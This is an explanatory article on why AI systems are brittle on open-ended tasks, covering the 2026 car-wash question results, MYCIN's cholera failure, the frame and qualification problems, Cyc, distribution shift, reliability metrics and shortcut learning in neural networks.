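# Brittleness of AI systems on open-ended tasks

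## What do brittleness and open-endedness mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is brittle when it performs well on the cases its makers expected but fails, often without warning, on slightly different ones. The word comes from metalworking, where a brittle part snaps instead of bending. Brittleness matters most in open-ended tasks because they keep producing cases that nobody expected. A task is open-ended when nobody has fully specified the goal, the permitted steps or the standard of success in advance.

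A small example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026, in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Wunderlich then asked 53 models the question ten times each for Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). The post announcing the results, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, reports that 11 models answered correctly on a single run and only 5 did so consistently over ten. In a comparison group of about 10,000 people, 71.5% chose driving.

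### The systems

A rule-based, or logic-based, system draws conclusions by applying hand-written rules to stated facts. The best-known kind is the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules. In a data-driven system, developers write a learning procedure that fits the program to examples, rather than writing its behaviour by hand.

A language model is a data-driven system, a network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and reason at length. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a company database, and reading the results. The harness (some researchers call it a scaffold) is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

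A score reflects both a model and its harness, because the harness alone can determine whether the model passes. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question with no other instructions, and the model failed all 20 trials. When it was also told to set out the situation, task, action and result in order, it passed 85% of trials. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all 100 trials when the same kind of instruction was used alone. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind commercial products use, the pass rate fell to 0% and 30%, over 20 trials each.

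### Four failures that look alike

People often use "brittle" for several different faults.

Inconsistency means different results on the same input. GPT-5 answered the car-wash question correctly in 7 runs out of 10, with nothing changed between runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then averages the scores over tasks. At p = 0.7 the score is 0.16. A high score is not evidence that a model is right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all ten of Wunderlich's runs, which gives it a perfect consistency score of 1.

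Sensitivity to small changes is a drop in performance when the wording or format changes but the task stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by dividing accuracy on the altered version by accuracy on the original, capping the ratio at 1. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using five paraphrases of every instruction and deliberately breaking some of the tools. Most models handled failed tools and reordered data well. Surprisingly, rephrased instructions caused more trouble, though the effect varied a lot between models and the newest ones did somewhat better.

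A distribution shift is a difference between the population of cases a system was trained on and the population it is used on. A single case unlike the training cases is called out-of-distribution. A common cause of failure under distribution shift is reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

Failure to change method is a separate problem, in which the system keeps using a procedure that no longer suits the task. Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) for this by varying the distance to the car wash from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they also varied the distance to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance along a similar curve for both errands. The need to bring the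 car shifted the curve by a roughly constant amount, when it should have made distance irrelevant. Six of the seven models preferred walking at 100 meters. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly preferred driving, but its curve had the same shape, and it got the answer right only because its preference for walking was already weak.

Inconsistency alone is not brittleness, because an agent can be erratic even on the cases its developers expected. The other three faults count as brittleness when a modest change in conditions causes a sharp drop in performance.

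### Well-structured and open-ended tasks

The classic account of open-endedness comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed the features that make a problem well structured:

- There is a definite test for a solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
- The solver can represent the start, the goal and every state in between.
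- It can also represent the moves, both the legal ones and any others it might consider.
- Whatever it learns about the problem fits into that same representation.
- If the problem involves the physical world, the representation predicts the effects of actions accurately.
- All this takes a practicable amount of computation.

An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features, so the difference is one of degree.

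Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game. The rules fix the legal moves and define checkmate, and a best move exists in principle. But no player can calculate it, so a program maximizes an approximate score instead, and when the opponent does something unexpected, the program has to set up the problem again. Chess programs have since overtaken every human player, so machines can excel at a task that is ill structured in Simon's sense.

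Designing a house can be more open-ended. The job is fairly well structured if the architect uses a standard plan. An architect who is trying to be creative has no definite test for the finished design and no complete list of materials or methods (Simon's list of possible materials includes ice and camel hides). Drawings and scale models help, but they do not predict every problem, such as a leaking roof. In Simon's account, the architect manages by breaking the work into parts. When thinking about heating, the architect recalls a required temperature, some possible fuels and a way to calculate heat loss, and for a while the problem is well structured. But a later decision about one part may undo an earlier decision about another without the architect noticing.

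Simon concluded from this, optimistically, that there was no real boundary between the two sorts of problem and no reason to think that machines would need some unknown new process to move from one to the other. He also observed that problems mostly become well structured while somebody is preparing them for a solver, which is relevant to how researchers test AI today. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated shopper or airline passenger. They describe the tasks as open-ended, and the conversations can go many ways. But to make grading possible, they wrote each request so that only one final state of the company's database would be correct, and they ran each retail task more than 40 times to find leftover ambiguities. Before the agent started, they had already done much of the structuring that a human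 clerk does on the job.

### A scale of flexibility

Flexibility is the ability to change methods when the problem or the surroundings change. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) ranks systems by their ability to generalize, or handle situations unlike those they have already encountered.

| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| No generalization | Only cases with no uncertainty about them | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every position |
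| Local generalization ("robustness") | New cases of a known kind, after many similar examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad generalization ("flexibility") | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme generalization | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |

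Chollet thought in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization, and he proposed a set of puzzles called ARC to measure progress beyond local generalization. His scale of generalization has held up better since then than his assessment of AI systems.

He also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developers. This distinction matters when comparing hand-written rules with learning. A hand-written program has no training experience, so the fair test is whether it handles cases its programmers never considered. Applying the same standard to a learning system stops developers from taking credit for flexibility when they foresaw the test and built in the answer.

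Researchers define "robustness" differently. Chollet uses the word only for local generalization, while Samvelyan calls an agent robust only if it can also handle settings it has never encountered (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2024).

### Types of distribution shift

Suppose an office trains a spam filter on its old mail, which staff have labeled as spam or wanted. Let x be a message and y its correct label. The filter can go wrong in three ways when the mail changes.

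Under covariate shift, the mix of messages P(x) changes while the correct label for each message, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, the office opens a branch in Lisbon and mail starts arriving in Portuguese. An advertisement for fake watches is still spam, but the filter was trained on few Portuguese messages.

Under label shift, the proportion of spam, P(y), changes, but what spam and wanted mail each look like, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose a phrase appears in 50% of spam and 10% of wanted mail. If 20% of all mail is spam, a message with the phrase is spam with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08), or about 0.56, so blocking it is a reasonable bet. If the internet provider begins removing most spam before it reaches the filter, and the proportion falls to 2%, that probability drops to about 0.09. A filter that still blocks messages with the phrase would then be blocking mostly wanted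 mail.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the right label for the same message changes. For example, the office moves into event planning, and staff now want the conference advertisements they used to mark as spam. More of the old data would not help, because the old labels for these messages are now wrong. Some authors use "concept drift" more loosely, for any change over time. Real changes often mix all three.

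### Measuring repeated attempts

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a single run is little evidence of how reliably a model performs a task. Three measures are standard. Pass@1 is the chance of success in one attempt, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits programming, where automatic tests can identify a working attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for jobs such as customer service, where every customer needs a correct result.

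If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, their estimates for that task are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. GPT-5's 7 correct answers in 10 give a pass@1 of 0.70. With k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 0.99, and pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29. The same ten runs can therefore look nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on which figure a developer publishes.

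By the same arithmetic, an agent with a high success rate can still be unlikely to succeed every time. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 chance of three successes in a row, and a 0.43 chance of eight. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent instead always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, its pass^3 is still 0.90.

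Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% on the retail tasks of τ-bench and a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so many of its failures must have been concentrated on particular tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the test in Southeast Asian languages, reports how consistent an agent is by dividing pass^k by pass@1. A ratio of 1 would mean that the agent solves each task either every time or never. GPT-4o's τ-bench figures give a ratio of about 0.4.

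### Why a low score is not enough

A low score may only mean that the test is hard, or it may reflect how the researchers chose the questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,145 questions that hide an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. But the researchers had first tried the questions on a strong model, selected the ones it got wrong and rewritten those it handled too easily. They say the test exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. Low scores can also come from errors in the test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

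Evidence of brittleness must show the same model and harness doing well on expected cases and badly on slightly different ones, over enough runs to rule out chance. Wu and colleagues come closer to this in a follow-up on cases where a model had noticed the trap and gone along with the request anyway. When they removed the original framing of the task, the model could often supply the relevant common sense, which the framing had kept out of its earlier answer.

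A high score needs the same check. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the reason for choosing the more demanding option. Claude Opus 4.6 chose that option essentially every time it was needed, but also in 18% of trials where it was not. Human raters chose it in 96% and 10% of cases, though their ratings also determined which questions were kept, which slightly inflates their results. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for the raters. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, so at least one model could tell the two versions apart about as well as people do.

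## Why did rule-based systems break outside their domain?

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had planned and usually did not recognize their own limits. His main example was MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

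### How MYCIN chained its rules

An expert system has a knowledge base of if-then rules and an inference engine, a general program that applies them. Rules form a chain when the conclusion of one is a condition of the next. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the MYCIN team's book on the project, describes two ways to run a chain. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts. Given A and the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C", it concludes B and then C. In backward chaining, the engine starts from the question of whether C is true. It needs B to establish C and A to establish B, so it asks the user about A.

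MYCIN mostly worked backward. To recommend a drug, it needed to know the organism's identity, so it checked the rules for identifying it and asked the doctor for any information they required, such as a stain result. Shortliffe (1976) gives a typical rule in *Details of the Consultation System*. If an organism's identity is uncertain and it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli.

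The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should strengthen belief in the conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x). It pursued a possibility only if the total passed 0.2. Two rules that each gave 0.1 for streptococcus came to 0.19, which was not enough on its own for MYCIN to pursue streptococcus.

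MYCIN did well on the cases it was built for. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases, from MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists among the Stanford physicians and 30% for the student. Ten cases is a small sample, and MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80, but it was clearly working at the level of specialists.

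### The cholera case

McCarthy told the program that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else.

Shortliffe's account shows the kind of rule behind this advice, though McCarthy does not quote the rule itself. For each organism it covered, MYCIN had one rule of the form "if the identity of the organism is X, choose from these drugs", with a number for how likely each drug was to work. The program selected drugs only by the organism's identity, then checked for reasons to avoid them, such as an allergy or, for tetracycline, a patient young enough to have developing bones and teeth. Tetracycline would presumably pass those checks for an adult with cholera and no allergies.

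The fact missing from the rules was that cholera causes a loss of fluids that can kill the patient while the drug is still working. Tetracycline would probably kill the bacteria, McCarthy wrote, but most likely the patient would be dead long before that. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, he explains that MYCIN never predicted what would happen to a patient under treatment. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but the program contained only their conclusions. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, and none for illness or death. (The MYCIN team traced if-then rules in medicine back to Babylonian tablets of about 650 B.C., and those did include the conclusion "he will die suddenly".)

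MYCIN was safer with an organism it did not cover at all than with cholera, for which it had an entry and returned an ordinary-looking prescription. Scientists identified the Legionnaires' disease bacterium only after the program was finished, so a doctor who typed in its name would get the reply "unrecognized response". McCarthy also entered a culture of amniotic fluid from a male patient, and the team concedes in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book, that MYCIN accepted it. The program had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nobody had written one connecting pregnancy with amniotic fluid.

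One trial is enough to establish failures like these, because MYCIN gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. It is unknown how often they would have mattered. McCarthy was deliberately looking for failures, and he granted that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhea as well. The team never tested MYCIN on hospital wards and retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978. The obstacles the team describes were largely practical, such as the 50 or 60 questions a doctor had to answer by typing.

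### The closed-world assumption

A program makes the closed-world assumption when it treats any statement it cannot derive as false. Suppose a hospital database records one penicillin allergy, Ann's. If a doctor asks whether Ben is allergic, the database returns "no". This is correct if the staff asked every patient about allergies, but the database returns the same answer if Ben arrived unconscious and nobody asked.

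Treating anything a database leaves out as false saves a lot of writing. In the *Common Sense Reasoning* part of his lecture, McCarthy describes a database that states that birds and airplanes can fly and leaves out camels, so nobody has to list everything that cannot fly.

MYCIN handled missing answers to its questions better than the hospital database did, since a doctor could answer "unknown". But its vocabulary was closed, including a fixed list of 120 organisms, and the team concluded that this type of system suits problems with a bounded and reasonably small vocabulary. Doctors also couldn't volunteer information. If no rule mentioned dehydration, a doctor couldn't report that the patient was badly dehydrated.

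### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). The problem arises when a program uses logic to reason about change.

Suppose a robot has a rule that painting a block blue makes the block blue. If the robot paints a red block that is on a table, any person would know that the block is still on the table afterward, but this doesn't follow from the rule, which only covers color. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" stating that a block on the table before painting is on the table after painting. With 20 possible actions and 50 facts, there are 1,000 combinations to cover. If each action changes two facts, 40 rules describe changes and the other 960 describe what stays the same.

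In 1991 the logician Ray Reiter published a method that needs only one such rule per fact. A fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. This reduces the 1,000 rules to 50. It largely solves the frame problem as a problem of notation, but only if somebody can list every action that affects each fact, which nobody can do for a kitchen or a hospital.

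MYCIN avoided the frame problem by not reasoning about change. A general fix for the cholera failure would have raised the problem, because the program would have needed to predict the course of the illness. McCarthy also pointed out that the systems he knew of in 1984 represented an event by the new situation it produced, which does not work when two things happen at once. In a cholera patient, the antibiotic kills the bacteria while the body loses fluid, and the outcome depends on which process is faster. Researchers have since developed logics for simultaneous events, but someone still has to state what the events are.

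### The qualification problem

The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything an action needs to succeed. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The rule "If you have a boat, you can cross" is false if there are no oars. The programmer can add the conditions that there are oars and rowlocks, that they fit each other, and that none of them are broken, but the rule will still be wrong if the boat leaks. A longer list also makes the rule harder to use, because the program has to establish every condition before it can conclude that you can cross.

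Drug rules have the same weakness. "If the organism is X, give tetracycline" assumes that the patient is not a small child, is not allergic, will take the medicine and will live long enough for it to work. MYCIN had rules for young children and allergies. McCarthy suggested that an advanced version might also need to consider whether patients will take the medicine, since they may refuse one that tastes bad unless someone convinces them it is necessary. The last assumption fails for cholera, which can kill a patient before the drug works.

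### The cost of getting knowledge from experts

If a system fails because it lacks rules, engineers can add more, but the MYCIN team called this step "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". An engineer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran some cases and went back to the specialist with the mistakes. MYCIN grew from 200 rules in 1975 to almost 500 in 1978.

The team mostly failed to manage without the engineer, and experts seemed to have less time in more complex fields. When experts used different concepts, no tool could reconcile them, so the team put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent. The team also considered having a program read journal articles, but concluded that preparing the articles would take as much thought as writing the rules.

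New rules also interact with old ones. Suppose one rule says that symptom Y supports disease Z with a certainty of 0.8, and an expert adds a rule giving symptom A about the same certainty. For a patient with both symptoms, MYCIN's formula gives a combined certainty of 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96. That is reasonable if the symptoms are independent, but if the same fever causes both, the program has counted one piece of evidence twice. Nothing in MYCIN prevented this, so the physicians who wrote and reviewed the rules had to notice it themselves.

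A rule to replace the patient's fluids would easily fix the cholera failure, but it would not help with a patient losing fluid from severe burns. McCarthy objected that an if-then rule captures a fact for only one use. People who know that colliding objects make a noise can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one they have just heard. A rule-based program would need a separate rule for each use.

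### Dreyfus's argument

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and again with his brother Stuart in *Mind over Machine* (1986), that rule-based systems had a more basic problem than missing rules, because skilled judgment does not consist of rules at all. Beginners follow rules, as when a learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named. Experts have met thousands of situations and see what the present one calls for, as when an experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the car. When an engineer asks experts for their rules, they fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, so a program built from those rules will not reach their level.

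Dreyfus also made a regress argument. Someone has to judge whether a rule applies to the case at hand. If they use another rule to judge that, they must also judge whether that rule applies, so at some point they must grasp the situation without a rule.

MYCIN is a good test of the claim about performance, and its results count against the claim. The program's ratings matched or beat those of the Stanford specialists, three of whom would have qualified as national experts by the study's own criteria. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the program being systematic, since it considers rare diseases every time. One of the ten patients had tuberculous meningitis, and a subtle clue was that the symptoms had begun a week before admission. MYCIN's prescription would have treated the disease, but five of the nine human prescriptions would not have. Programs also came to match or beat experts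 at chess, another of Dreyfus's examples of intuitive skill, once they could search enough positions.

The regress argument holds up better. In the meningitis study, physicians had already examined the patients and decided what to record, and MYCIN worked from a written summary. All ten cases were also known to be meningitis, so MYCIN never had to judge whether its rules applied. The cholera case required that judgment, and MYCIN had no way to make it. Still, Dreyfus's argument is about rules that people write down, so it does not show that a machine could never learn such judgment from examples.

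### Logic that allows exceptions

McCarthy proposed changing the logic. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding a fact never removes a conclusion, but in everyday reasoning a new fact can remove one. In McCarthy's example, you know that he has a car, so you may decide to ask him for a ride. You drop the idea when you learn that the car is being repaired, and take it up again when you learn that it will be ready in half an hour.

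Non-monotonic logics allow this. In Reiter's default logic, a rule can say that if something is a bird, and nothing known contradicts its flying, then it flies. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal:

- If x is a bird and x is not abnormal, x flies.
- If x is a penguin, x is abnormal.

If the program is told only that Tweety is a bird, it concludes that Tweety flies. If it is later told that Tweety is a penguin, it withdraws the conclusion, and nobody has to rewrite the first rule. This seems to solve the qualification problem, because the program can assume that the boat has no leak until it is told otherwise. It also seems to solve the frame problem, because the program can assume by default that things stay as they are.

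Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale found a difficulty with the second idea in the 1980s. In their example, the Yale shooting problem, a turkey named Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits a moment and shoots at Fred. The program knows that shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him, and it assumes as few changes as possible. Two stories fit:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
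|---|---|---|---|
| Expected story | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Fred dead |
| Unwanted story | Gun loaded, Fred alive | Gun unloaded, Fred alive | Fred alive |

Apart from the loading, each story contains one change. Fred dies in the first, and the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait in the second. Minimizing change does not favor either story, so the program cannot conclude that Fred is dead. Logicians later found several solutions. Reiter's 1991 method gives the right answer because waiting is not on the list of actions that unload a gun, but it again depends on a complete list of causes.

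These logics give a program a sound way to withdraw a conclusion when it receives an exception, but they do not supply the exceptions. Even with a default rule for tetracycline, MYCIN would have recommended the drug for cholera unless somebody had told it about the fluids.

### Cyc

In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to supply the missing knowledge by writing down common sense by hand. His staff would encode knowledge as statements of logic, and a computer would combine them to reach conclusions. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, describes this as a classic plan that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognized, at least in concept.

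In such a system, one general rule can replace millions of separate entries. Suppose Cyc contains 10,000 categories of living things, which form about 50 million pairs. It would be absurd to enter "no mouse is a moose" and all the others separately. Cyc can instead use the rule that two categories have no members in common unless one is known to include the other. This is a closed-world assumption, so a missing fact can lead to a false conclusion. If nobody has entered that whales are mammals, Cyc will conclude that no whale is a mammal.

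Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would begin to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own scientific experiments. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post quoting an essay by Yuxi Liu, reports that Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Each assertion cost only about $7, but nobody knew how many would be enough, and the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted did not come.

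Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Lucid, a company set up to sell the technology, was working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor would type a request in English, and the system was supposed to return suitable patients and its reasons for choosing them. Despite three decades of recorded common sense, Cyc still needed work for each new domain. For this one, Lucid had to add new information to the knowledge base and build a new interface.

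In the essay *Cyc*, Liu judges the project a failure and says there is still no evidence of general intelligence in the system. Liu is a critic, but the verdict is hard to dispute when measured against Lenat's own predictions. It is harder to say whether Cyc was less brittle than a system like MYCIN, because outsiders cannot test it. Liu criticizes Cycorp, the company that developed Cyc, for its secrecy.

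### Where logic works well

Logic works best where people can state all the objects and rules in advance. One example is XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its VAX computers. The parts came from the company's own catalog, and its engineers knew which ones fit together.

Proof checking is a pure example of a rule-based task. A mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each line is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a permitted rule to earlier lines. For example, the program accepts "Q" if the earlier lines are "P" and "if P then Q", but rejects it if they are "P" and "if Q then P". In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-color theorem that a program called Coq had checked in this way. The theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions have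 different colors.

None of the causes of MYCIN's failure arises in proof checking. The closed-world assumption is harmless because a proof may use only what is stated. Nothing changes over time, so there is no frame problem, and each rule of inference comes with its complete list of conditions. A checker is therefore as reliable on an unfamiliar theorem as on a familiar one, which is why some recent systems have a language model propose proof steps and a checker accept or reject them. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, since a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

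## Why do systems that learn from data fail when conditions change?

Writing rules by hand was the bottleneck for MYCIN and Cyc. Systems that learn from examples avoid it, but the rules they learn depend on which examples the developers happened to collect.

### What training minimizes

Suppose developers have n examples, each with an input x and its correct answer y. They choose a loss, which is a number for how bad an answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training adjusts the program to make its average loss on the examples as small as possible:

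average loss = (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example n) / n

A program could do well on this measure by memorizing its examples, so developers withhold a random sample from training and test the program on that. A good score on the withheld examples is evidence that the program will do well on further cases from the same source, but it doesn't guarantee good results on cases from other sources. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that most machine-learning research assumes that training and test data come from one fixed distribution.

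An average error rate can also hide poor performance on rare cases. Suppose the office spam filter from the first section is wrong about 2% of English messages and 40% of Portuguese ones. If 1% of the mail is in Portuguese, its overall error is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4%. Eliminating every error on Portuguese messages would reduce that by only 0.4 percentage points, so training gains little from it. Once the Lisbon branch opens and half the mail is in Portuguese, the same filter is wrong 21% of the time.

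### The no-free-lunch theorem

Any rule that goes beyond its training examples depends on an assumption about the cases they don't cover. Suppose a filter uses three yes-or-no features of a message. That gives eight kinds of message, and the training examples cover six. There are four ways to label the other two. If all four are equally likely, any prediction gets one of the two right on average, whatever method produced it.

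David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this result. All learning methods have the same accuracy on cases missing from the training data when averaged over every possible way of labeling the cases.

The theorem implies that examples are never enough without assumptions, and that an assumption which helps with one kind of problem will hurt with another. It does not explain any particular failure, nor does it prove that machines cannot learn to handle anything new, though people sometimes cite it for that. Most of the labelings in the average have no pattern, and a person could not predict them either. In real mail, similar messages usually have the same label, so a method that assumes this will beat one that doesn't.

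A neural network's assumptions come from its design and training procedure, and they are often hard to identify. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls the whole set of assumptions the model's inductive bias.

### A limit on how far error can rise

Some changes in conditions are harmless, and Ben-David and colleagues worked out what this depends on. Let S be the source domain, which supplies the training examples, and T the target domain, where people use the system. Let H be the set of rules that the learning method can choose from, and h any one of them. For yes-or-no decisions, they proved that

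ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The symbols mean the following:

- ε_T(h) is the probability that h is wrong on a case from the target domain.
- ε_S(h) is the probability that h is wrong on a case from the source domain, which is the part that training reduces.
- d(S, T) is a distance between the domains. For any two rules in H, compare how often they disagree with each other in S and in T. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair of rules produces.
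- λ is the error of the best shared rule. This is the rule in H with the lowest total error over both domains, and λ is its error in S plus its error in T.

The proof uses the best shared rule, h*. On a target case, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two rules disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the rules disagree in T. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement in S plus ½ d(S, T). In S, the rules can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

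Developers can estimate the first two terms before they release a system. They can estimate the source error from held-out examples, and they can approximate the distance by training a second program to tell unlabeled cases from the two domains apart. Using estimates adds a term to the bound, which shrinks as the samples grow. But λ depends on the correct answers in the target domain, which developers usually lack. If λ is large, no available rule works well in both domains, and developers cannot expect training on the source domain alone to produce a rule that works well in the target domain.

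### Which rule does training select?

Suppose a hospital trains a program to detect a disease from scans. One of its scanners leaves a mark on the image, and staff send most of the sick patients to that scanner. Diagnosing by the mark is therefore correct 95% of the time, while diagnosing by a real sign of the disease is correct 90% of the time. At a second hospital, diagnosing by the mark is correct only 50% of the time, but diagnosing by the sign is still correct 90% of the time.

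For simplicity, this example assumes that half the patients at each hospital are sick, that each clue is wrong equally often for sick and healthy patients, and that the two clues err independently. The mark and the sign then disagree on 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of scans at the first hospital and on 50% at the second. If they are the only two rules available, half the distance is 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36. The sign is the best shared rule, so λ is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

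| Rule | Error at the first hospital | Error at the second hospital | Upper bound on the second error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the mark | 5% | 50% | 5 + 36 + 20 = 61% |
| Follow the sign | 10% | 10% | 10 + 36 + 20 = 66% |

Training at the first hospital selects the mark because its error rate there is 5%, compared with 10% for the other rule. Held-out scans from the same hospital confirm the choice, and more scans from there would only make it more certain, since the mark is the better predictor at that hospital. The bound is correct for both rules but doesn't help to choose between them. Its distance and λ terms are the same for every rule, so the mark's lower error at the first hospital also gives it the lower bound.

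A program that used both clues would do no better than one that used only the mark. When the clues disagree at the first hospital, the mark is right 0.095 / 0.14 = 68% of the time, so the most accurate policy is always to follow the mark. Adding scans from the second hospital makes the sign the more accurate rule once those scans make up more than a ninth of the training data.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token in its X-rays. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the network could guess fairly well whether a patient had it from the hospital alone.

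Networks that classify photographs of skin lesions have had similar problems. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2018 network that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had often measured the malignant ones. Another network relied on the ink that doctors draw around lesions they suspect. The ink helps classify old photographs, but it will be missing if the network is meant to examine patients before a doctor does.

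### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues point out that a shortcut also works on held-out data of the same kind, so an ordinary test does not reveal it. They demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions.

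At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would choose shape, but the pictures gave the network no reason to prefer it. The network used position because of its design. It was fully connected, meaning every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before, so it could easily link particular positions to particular answers. The researchers note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

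Real photographs contain many shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will identify most cows but miss one on a beach. Networks also relied heavily on texture, and a standard network classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets will solve this, because most cows in a larger collection of photographs would still be on grass.

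They also argue that networks do generalize, but in unintended ways. For example, a network trained to recognize guitars will confidently identify a guitar in an abstract pattern it has never encountered.

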